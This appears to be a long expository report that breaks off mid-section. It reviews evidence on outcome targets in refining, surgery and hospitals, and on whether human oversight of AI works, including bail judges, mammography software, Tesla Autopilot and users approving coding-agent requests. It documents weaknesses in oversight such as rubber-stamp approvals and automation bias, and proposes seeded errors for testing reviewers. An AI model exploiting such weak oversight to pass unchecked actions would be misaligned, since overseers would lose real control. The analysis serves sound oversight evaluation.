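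The bonus scheme's contribution to the explosion is harder to judge. Cost counted for five times as much as safety in the scheme, and the CSB linked years of budget cuts to poor maintenance and training, so a better safety measure with the same 10% weight might have changed little. But the injury rate did affect at least one decision. A BP vice president said executives had considered intervening further at Texas City and held back because injury rates had improved.

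The refinery's incident records were also incomplete. Eight days before the explosion, its business plan included a warning that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". Of the eight earlier incidents involving the same stack and drum, staff had not entered three in any BP database, and the company had investigated only two as safety incidents.

At the CSB's urging, BP set up an outside panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) accepted that BP had made its workers' everyday tasks much safer. But it concluded that BP, like other companies, had mistaken this for evidence that the risk of fires and explosions was under control. It also thought that BP's system probably led staff to report too few incidents and near misses. The panel wanted BP to track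 both lagging indicators, which count things that have gone wrong, and leading indicators, which show whether staff are maintaining the safeguards.

### Four tiers of indicators

The American Petroleum Institute (API) published a standard set of such indicators in 2010. Keim's *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (2012) describes its four tiers. The thresholds below come from a companion guide, *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body.

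| Tier | What it counts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | A death or an injury that keeps a worker off the job; a fire costing at least $100,000 |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A less serious recordable injury; a fire costing $2,500 to $100,000 |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems | Operating outside safe limits; a failed inspection of a pipe or vessel |
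| 4 | How well people maintain the safeguards | Safety training, equipment checks and repairs completed on schedule |

A fall from a ladder doesn't count in the top two tiers unless a release caused it. The lower tiers are meant to detect problems earlier. In the five years before the Texas City explosion, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups. These events would now fit naturally in Tier 3. But operators had not reported them, and managers had not looked for them in the computer records, so the new category would have helped only if someone had entered them.

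API's *Recommended Practice 754* treats Tiers 1 and 2 as suitable for public reporting and keeps Tiers 3 and 4 for use inside each plant. Keim attributes this to differences between plants, which are too great for one definition of a near miss to fit them all. Operators are probably also more honest about near misses under this division, because reporting one doesn't lower the company's public score.

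The public figures can still fall without any gain in safety. The Tier 1 rate is the number of events per 200,000 hours worked, so a refinery with three events in 2 million hours has a rate of 0.3. If its staff work 3 million hours the next year and it has three events again, the rate drops to 0.2. Changes in definitions can also lower the figures. The 2021 revision moved outdoor spills of strong acids from Tier 1 to Tier 2, and CCPS warns that this may reduce the reported count without reducing the amount spilled.

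By 2011, companies with about nine-tenths of American refining capacity were reporting under the standard. Such wide use does not show that the standard has prevented explosions.

### New York's death rates for heart surgeons

In 1989, New York became the first American state to require public reporting of heart surgery results, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026). The main figure is the share of patients who die in hospital or soon after the operation, which is clearly the right harm to measure.

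A surgeon who takes very sick patients will lose more of them, so the state adjusts for risk. *Association Between Cardiac Surgeons’ Number of Years in Practice and Surgical Outcomes* describes the figures the state publishes for each surgeon: the actual death rate, an expected rate that a statistical model calculates from the patients' characteristics and other illnesses, and a risk-adjusted rate. The state divides the actual rate by the expected one and multiplies the result by the statewide average. Here are two invented surgeons in a state where 2% of patients die:

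| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 200 |
| Deaths | 6 (3%) | 3 (1.5%) |
| Expected deaths | 8 (4%) | 2 (1%) |
| Actual divided by expected | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 1.5% | 3% |

Surgeon A lost twice as many patients but comes out better, because the model expected even more deaths.

Edward Hannan and colleagues, including the state's health commissioner, reported in 1994 that the risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery had fallen by 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. The actual rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. Much of the difference came from the expected rate, which rose from 2.62% to 3.54%. Either surgeons were operating on much sicker patients or hospitals were recording more of their patients' illnesses.

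Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld showed in 1995 that the recording of patients' illnesses had changed a great deal. Between 1989 and 1991, the share of bypass patients with recorded chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4%, and the share with recorded heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. These increases are too large for two years to be explained by sicker patients alone. Some of the increase may have come from correcting careless earlier records, so it doesn't prove that anybody lied, but it makes the 41% figure hard to accept as a measure of better surgery.

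Better evidence of improvement comes from a 1998 study by Eric Peterson and colleagues, which compared elderly bypass patients across the country. Deaths within 30 days fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, against 19% nationally. Deaths are difficult to hide, and the national comparison accounts for general progress in surgery. One plausible reason for New York's larger fall is that 27 surgeons who did few bypass operations, and whose combined risk-adjusted death rate had been 11.9%, stopped doing them there between 1989 and 1992. But deaths fell about as fast in Massachusetts, which didn't publish such results at the time.

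Whether surgeons began to avoid the sickest patients is more disputed. In a survey that Joshua Burack and colleagues published in 1999, 62% of the New York heart surgeons who replied said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, mainly because of the public reports. Admitting this was against the surgeons' own interest, though many disliked the reports and had a reason to complain. Peterson's team found no sign that elderly New Yorkers were losing access to surgery or leaving the state to get it.

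David Dranove and colleagues (2003) avoided part of this problem by studying elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, in New York and Pennsylvania, which had adopted similar reports. They used other states as a comparison. If surgeons were turning away sick patients, bypass patients should have become healthier relative to heart attack patients in general, and they did. Sicker patients did worse overall. According to *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a review of such studies, there was also statistically marginal evidence that the average death rate in the two states had risen by 0.45 percentage points.

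This is the most worrying result for supporters of report cards, because a surgeon's published death rate leaves out anyone the surgeon refused to treat. But it comes from one study of the programme's early years, and the study's estimate of extra deaths is weak. The evidence that healthier patients were selected for surgery is stronger. Some refusals may also have been right, since surgery doesn't help every very sick patient.

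### Medicare's penalties for readmissions

Under a 2010 law, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, cuts payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than a model predicts. The penalties began in October 2012 and at first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. They now cover more conditions and can reach 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments.

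Rachael Zuckerman and colleagues (2016) followed 3,387 hospitals and found that readmissions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015 for the three conditions subject to penalties, and from 15.3% to 13.1% for other conditions. The larger fall suggests that hospitals responded to the penalties. But a hospital can keep a returning patient "under observation" for a day or two, which doesn't count as a readmission. Such stays rose from 2.6% to 4.7% of discharges for the penalised conditions. Hospitals where these stays grew most did not have larger falls in readmissions, so relabelling probably explains little of the decline.

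A change in paperwork may explain more. Around the start of 2011, Medicare's electronic claims began to accept more diagnoses for each patient, so patients looked sicker on paper and risk-adjusted readmission rates fell. Christopher Ody and colleagues estimated in 2019 that this change accounted for about half of the apparent improvement in risk-adjusted rates. As in New York, a change in the records made the results look better, although here no hospital had to cheat.

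The more serious charge is that the penalties caused deaths. A hospital avoids a readmission when it sends a struggling patient home from its emergency department, and a death at home doesn't count as a readmission.

Ankur Gupta and colleagues examined 115,245 heart failure patients at 416 hospitals. Between the years before the law and the penalty period, the 30-day readmission rate fell from 20.0% to 18.4%, while the 30-day death rate rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that made heart failure patients sicker over those years could have produced the same result.

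Rishi Wadhera and colleagues (2018) studied about 8 million Medicare hospital stays, allowing for the earlier trend in deaths. Among heart failure patients, the death rate within 30 days of leaving hospital was already rising, by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods they compared. It rose by 0.49 points after the law passed and by 0.52 points after the penalties began. The death rate also rose faster among pneumonia patients, but not among heart attack patients. Most of the increase was among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning people away.

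Rohan Khera and colleagues (2018) analysed much the same population month by month and found no change in the trend when the law passed or the penalties started. Deaths after discharge for heart failure rose from 7.4% in 2006 to 9.2% in 2014, but deaths in hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5%. Some patients who would once have died in hospital were probably dying at home or in a hospice instead. Kumar Dharmarajan and colleagues (2017) compared hospitals and found that those with larger falls in readmissions had, if anything, slightly better trends in deaths. If cutting readmissions killed patients, those hospitals should have had worse trends.

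The comparison between hospitals is probably the best evidence against a large harm. It can't exclude a smaller one, because well-run hospitals may reduce both readmissions and deaths, which would hide the harm at other hospitals. The dispute has lasted mainly because the penalties applied to nearly all ordinary hospitals at once, leaving no good comparison group. If Medicare had introduced the penalties in random order, as Norwegian researchers did with the surgical checklist, it might have settled the question within a few years.

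### Better adjustment, audits and lower stakes

Defenders of targets usually recommend better risk adjustment, which removes much of the unfairness but not all of the temptation to turn away high-risk patients. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of dying, but the model uses only recorded illnesses and estimates 10%. Accepting the patient adds an average of 0.3 deaths to the surgeon's actual total but only 0.1 to the expected total. Even with a perfect model, luck would still affect the results. If a surgeon has 100 patients and two expected deaths, one extra death raises the adjusted rate by half.

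New York later began excluding heart attack patients in shock from its published results for angioplasty, a procedure that opens blocked arteries. James McCabe and colleagues found that after this change, made in 2006, doctors performed angioplasty on more of these patients, and deaths among them fell faster than in comparison states. This suggests that public reporting had discouraged doctors from treating them, and that a regulator can fix such a problem once it knows about it. But the exclusion also means that nobody outside the hospital sees the results for the patients most likely to die.

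To catch false records, New York's health department checks samples of patients' charts against what hospitals report, so a hospital that reports a lung disease the patient doesn't have risks being caught. But auditors will accept a real lung disease that the hospital wouldn't have bothered to record before, and a chart audit won't find patients who never had the operation.

Another response is to keep measuring outcomes but stop rewarding them. In the early 1990s, all 23 heart surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont shared their results with each other, visited each other's hospitals and trained in improvement methods. Gerald O'Connor and colleagues reported 74 fewer deaths than expected afterwards, a reduction of 24%. The study had no comparison group outside the region, but the reduction was similar to New York's, and the surgeons were not publicly ranked.

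Texas City is a warning against relying on measures that carry no rewards or penalties, which may stay accurate because nobody cares about them. The refinery tracked the share of process-safety repairs and other actions that staff finished on time. BP removed this figure from the bonus formula in 2003, and the share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process-safety manager linked the fall to the bonus change.

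### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Aviation encourages people to report mistakes in another way. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The FAA wanted pilots to report such mistakes, but they were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

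A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes what happened and gives a name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA's analysts read the report and may call with questions. They date-stamp the strip and return it, remove anything else that could identify the person, and add the account to a public database. If they see an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, they alert whoever can fix it.

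In return, the FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except for accidents and crimes. If the agency learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot can show the stamped strip, filed within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA gives up some punishments and learns of mistakes it would otherwise never have heard about. That seems worthwhile, because a report can lead to a better chart for everyone, while a suspension teaches only one pilot.

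The system has received more than two million reports, but nobody can use them to measure how often a problem occurs. Suppose pilots fly at the wrong altitude 1,000 times in a year and report 10% of these errors. The next year they make 500 errors, but a safety campaign persuades them to report 20%. The database has 100 reports for each year, although the number of errors has halved. The offer of immunity also affects the numbers, since pilots have more reason to file if they think a controller noticed. Several people may also report the same event. NASA warns users about these limitations. Reports of a hundred separate, genuine events do show that a problem happened at least a hundred times, which can be enough to justify investigating it. The incident reports that some laws now require from AI companies don't measure rates either.

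Using the number of reports as a target would also make it useless as a measure. An airline that rewarded its managers for fewer reports would get fewer reports, whether or not it had fewer incidents. To measure the incident rate, the FAA needs radar data or an observer in the cockpit.

### How much of the objection survives?

The evidence doesn't support abandoning outcome targets. New York's figures identified some dangerous surgeons and probably contributed to the fall in deaths there. The Texas City case supports using a different measure. BP chose a poor one, even though it already had the leak figures that would have revealed the danger.

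Measuring everyone who might have been treated would remove much of the reward for choosing easy cases. Dranove's team followed all heart attack patients, for example. The Auckland researchers who studied the surgical checklist used another good measure, the number of days a patient spends alive and out of hospital. Letting patients die at home could improve a hospital's readmission rate, but it wouldn't improve this figure.

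The objection remains strong where the people being judged both choose the cases and write the records. A regulator can remove one of these powers by collecting the data itself or assigning cases at random, but either is expensive, and surgeons will always have some say over whom they operate on. The regulator should therefore expect part of any reported improvement to be false, especially in the first years after attaching a penalty, and should check it against a figure that nobody is paid to improve. It also has to keep inspecting, because even accurate figures can miss a danger, as they did at Davis-Besse.

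## What results has human oversight of AI produced?

Governments began requiring human oversight of AI before they had much evidence that it worked. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies on how people should oversee the algorithms that public bodies use. Just over half were laws or bills, and the others included official guidance, court rulings and manuals for particular tools.

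| What the policy asks for | Number of policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No important decision by a machine alone | 20 | A person who approves everything satisfies the wording |
| A person with discretion to disagree | 14 | People tend to override the algorithm in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients have done poorly in studies |

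Green concluded that people can't reliably do what human oversight policies expect of them. For example, police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them to be correct three times as often as they were.

Green also concluded that the policies can do harm, because they make a bad algorithm look safe and shift the blame for its mistakes. After a false match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it, although the chief put the system's error rate at 96%. The worry about false reassurance has some support from psychology. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human takes part, but much weaker evidence that the human reduces the risks.

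Green opposes letting algorithms make government decisions without humans. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to publish evidence that people can oversee an algorithm, and get approval from the public or an elected body, before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would first run cheap experiments on volunteers, then repeat them with the officials who would use the algorithm, and keep recording overrides after the system is introduced.

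Green surveys the policies thoroughly but does not systematically review the evidence on oversight. The paper doesn't count the studies on each side, and many of the experiments it cites tested members of the public on simplified tasks. Larger reviews have since appeared.

### Do people improve on the AI's own results?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, most of it older than today's chatbots. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers had AI agents find and analyse newer experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images, and the results were similar.

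| | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last two rows give differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, −0.35 means that people working with AI scored 3.5 points lower than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

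AI clearly helps people, but an overseer has to improve on the AI's own results. Their success depends largely on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* found gains when people were better than the AI and losses when the AI was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the effect sizes as +0.46 for the gains and −0.54 for the losses. Organisations often adopt AI for tasks it does better than their staff, and those are the tasks where an overseer is most likely to make the results worse.

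In one trial, doctors who could consult GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did little better on a test of diagnostic reasoning than doctors who could not. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%.

The average may not hold for every kind of oversight, because results varied enormously between experiments and only 171 of the 1,955 newer comparisons included a test of the AI alone. The method is also slightly biased against the combinations, because it compares them with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, and that result may have been partly luck. AI agents extracted the data and could have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand.

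The experiments mostly measured average performance, which is a poor test of someone whose job is to stop a rare disaster. That person could slow the system down, lower its average score and still be worth having.

The update found that combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations from the AI were also associated with better results, but only when the combinations were compared with people working alone. Explanations could raise scores by persuading people to follow a good system more often, without helping them catch more errors. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations. Vaccaro and colleagues describe these patterns as exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

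### Judges who override a risk score

Courts have relied heavily on human discretion to make algorithms acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score at sentencing, provided they remained free to disagree with it. The court upheld the sentence in the case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so there needs to be evidence that it changes them for the better.

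Some of that evidence comes from bail decisions. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial, often using a score that predicts whether the person will miss court or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied these decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), reports that judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

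A harsh judge releases few defendants, so few released defendants get into trouble. To avoid rewarding harshness, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, the algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge will have detained some of those 80, so nobody can observe how those detainees would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this from the cases of other judges, particularly lenient ones who released nearly everyone with a low score. This works because the court's way of assigning cases gave judges on comparable shifts a similar mix of defendants.

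Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. About 90% did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that the sample had only 62 judges, so about six did better than the algorithm.

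The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an auditor who tracked only override rates could not have told them apart. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges, but not the better ones, also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

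A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems at first to contradict this. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 1,900 hearings in which it was decided at random whether the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation. Seeing it raised the judge's agreement with it from 70% to 75% of cases but did not make the decisions more accurate. Always following the recommendation, or using a large language model, would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

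The two studies measured different things. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge, working alone, imposed it in 25%. Most of the algorithm's extra errors were recommendations of cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The mid-Atlantic study removed this kind of difference by holding the release rate fixed. A judge who ranks defendants by risk less accurately than an algorithm can still make better decisions if the algorithm is too harsh. But a county could also make the algorithm less harsh, which would probably be more reliable than expecting judges to correct it case by case.

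Overrides can also change who is harmed by errors. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges in Kentucky overrode recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and racial disparities in release widened. In Virginia, a risk tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges often departed from it, which limited the increase.

Making judges more accountable does not seem to help much. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges followed recommendations to detain much more often just before they faced re-election, with little change in misconduct by defendants. Recommendations may partly protect judges from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to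 40% in borderline cases, and suggests that it changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who can point to the recommendation may have less to fear if a released defendant commits a crime.

### Managers who override a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern at 15 companies hiring for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone. After the test was introduced, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because the companies spent weeks training new workers and half left within about 99 days.

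The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went without a job. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, and there was no sign that these workers made up for it by being more productive. If managers had made exceptions because they had good private information, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

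Companies sometimes hired an applicant whom a manager had passed over the month before, which allowed a more direct comparison. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer, once hired, than the red one did. Those passed over for a yellow applicant stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The study is weaker than a randomised trial. The researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been second choices after a green applicant declined. They controlled for local job markets and the mix of applicants, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. The result also concerns managers who made more exceptions than their colleagues, so it does not show that every exception was a mistake.

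### Two generations of mammography software

Breast screening is the best test of software that assists an expert, because researchers can count the cancers that screening misses. The first widely used software, called computer-aided detection, marked suspicious spots on an X-ray and left the decision to a radiologist. American regulators approved it in 1998, and Medicare paid extra for it. By 2008, radiologists were using it for about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

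The outcome studies were disappointing. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported on 43 screening centres, seven of which had adopted the software. After adopting it, those seven correctly cleared 87.2% of healthy women, down from 90.2%, and their biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers they found hardly changed, at about 4.2 per 1,000 mammograms. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 digital mammograms and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 with or without the software. Radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software missed more cancers when they used it.

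These were not randomised trials, so centres that bought the software may have differed from the others. But an effect large enough to justify such wide use should still have shown up. The software had seemed certain to help because it could point to real tumours, much as drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats had seemed certain to help.

Newer software has done better in MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, and two radiologists read those scored as high-risk, while one radiologist read each of the others. The software also marked suspicious areas, as older software did.

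*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years. The detection and workload figures below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

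| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it narrowly passed.

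The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant, but this percentage goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared as interval cancers. The rest of the extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, or never. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful. The trial has not shown whether fewer women will die.

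The MASAI trial tested the removal of a human safeguard. In the AI group, one radiologist instead of two read most women's mammograms, and screening got no worse and probably improved. A hospital that had judged the second reader by its purpose would have kept it for everyone, which would have taken much more of radiologists' time. Every mammogram in the trial still had at least one human reader, so the results can't show what a radiologist adds to the AI.

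### Endoscopists after a period of using AI

An overseer has to stay good at the task, and depending on AI could erode that skill. During a colonoscopy, AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. In randomised trials, doctors detected more growths with this help, but in a study published in 2025, researchers examined what happens when the AI is off.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI for some patients. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

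The fall of six percentage points in three months may not reflect lost skill, though it would be alarming if it did. The doctors knew which procedures had AI, and the patients who went without it may have differed from earlier patients. Even with AI, the detection rate was only about 25%, lower than before the AI was introduced, which suggests that something besides lost skill had changed, such as the mix of patients or the workload. The study is a good reason to keep measuring doctors' unaided detection rates, but it is not strong evidence of how fast their skill declines.

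### Drivers who supervise Tesla's Autopilot

The closest a regulator has come to judging human oversight of AI by its results is a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In August 2021, the road-safety agency NHTSA began investigating whether drivers were doing so.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports on an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that reviewed 956 reported crashes. Investigators had enough detail on 109 frontal crashes to estimate when an attentive driver could have seen the hazard, and in 59 of them it was visible for at least five seconds before impact. Five seconds is long enough to brake, so many of these drivers were probably not watching. The investigators also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the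 system apparently played a part. As with air accidents, crash reports can't show what share of the system's mistakes people caught.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, accepting that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that made the warnings more prominent and added checks on the driver's attention, especially away from motorways and near traffic lights. Teslarati reports that drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose automatic steering.

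In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy in Tesla's Autopilot recall had worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began between updated and older cars. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reports that part of the remedy was also optional and that drivers could easily reverse it.

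The 20 crashes are weak evidence that the remedy failed, because with two million cars on the road, some would crash even if the update had prevented most accidents. To judge the update's effect, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile driven on Autopilot before and after it, on similar roads. The camera test is more informative because it examined the safeguard directly, though only in one condition.

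By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is a process measure and doesn't show whether drivers now pay enough attention, which was the inquiry's original question.

### Users who approve an AI agent's actions

AI coding agents can run commands and change files on a user's computer, and many ask for permission first. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission.

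In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic reported that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looks wrong.

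None of these figures measures the share of dangerous requests that users catch. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 would do damage. A user who approves 93% of them rejects 70, and those 70 could include all the dangerous requests or none. The high approval rate may mean that users have stopped reading the requests, as doctors do when they get too many drug alerts, or that the agent rarely asks for anything unreasonable. The more frequent interruptions by experienced users may mean that they are better at spotting mistakes or that they give the agent harder work.

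### Where oversight has helped

One of the clearest successes comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault.

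The workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had reason to doubt a score that didn't fit. The study could not show whether children were safer as a result. But the fault, rather like a planted error, showed that the workers were not just approving what the software displayed. The most successful bail judges also seem to have made good use of facts missing from the score.

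Human judgement can also help when people reach it separately from the AI. In a Swedish screening study called ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. Karin Dembrower and colleagues could therefore compare several arrangements on the same 55,581 women:

| Who read the mammograms | Cancers found |
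|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

Adding one radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers, and adding a second found another 8. The label "AI alone" slightly overstates the AI's independence, because radiologists discussed every suspicious image before recalling a woman, whether a person or the AI had flagged it. Even so, the study isolates what the human readers contributed, which MASAI could not do.

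This is probably because people and AI miss different cancers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a similar result for more than 2,100 written medical cases. Groups that combined diagnoses from doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different errors, which tended to cancel out. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may lose this advantage, like a nurse who hears the dose before checking it.

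Independent reading takes more work, since the person has to do the whole task instead of glancing at an answer. It also won't help a reviewer who is much less accurate than the AI and can't tell which of them is right. The doctors who consulted GPT-4 were in roughly that position, and the models available now are far stronger. The call workers in Allegheny County had a more lasting advantage, because even a better model would have lacked the information they heard on the call unless the county gave it the recording.

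## Which lessons carry over to testing human oversight of AI?

The software fault in Allegheny County tested the call workers by accident. An organisation could run the same kind of test on purpose, by planting wrong outputs and counting how many its reviewers catch. Whether it needs to depends on how much it could learn from ordinary use, as airlines and hospitals often have. Several conditions made that possible:

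| Condition | Example from another industry |
|---|---|
| A stable system | The heart drugs stayed the same throughout the trial |
| Counted exposure | Hospitals know how many operations they performed |
| Visible harm | Nobody overlooks a crashed airliner |
| Separate failures | One surgeon's mistake doesn't make other surgeons repeat it |
| A duty to report | American airlines must tell the NTSB about an accident |
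| An independent investigator | The NTSB did not write the rules it may have to criticise |

No industry meets all of these perfectly. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) point out that aircraft are standardised while patients vary, and that aviation has better-funded central bodies. They suggest these differences may partly explain why flying has become safer faster than medicine.

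A comparison can also be useful when the match is poor. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, many of them about weapons and treaties. In reply to the common objection that the two technologies are too different, Hatz argues that if a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, it is useful to know that and why.

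### Complete logs, but no answer key

Exposure is much easier to count for AI than for most human work. Johanna Westbrook's team had to watch 298 nurses to find out how they checked medicines. Software can record every output, what the reviewer did with it and how long the review took. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting rules for such records in the logging part of their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

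A log can also preserve the system's original output, so an auditor can compare it with the reviewer's final decision. By contrast, a hospital cannot look up which patients would have died without a surgical checklist.

The log doesn't show which outputs were correct, though. Ong and colleagues suggest that hospitals monitor how often clinicians agree with the AI, to detect overreliance. Agreement rates can reveal bad oversight but can't confirm that oversight is good. Suppose a system gets 200 of its 10,000 outputs wrong. If a reviewer overturned only 40 outputs, an auditor can tell without rechecking any cases that the reviewer caught at most 20% of the errors. A higher number of overturned outputs would prove little, as with the approval rates for Claude Code.

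### Frequent updates

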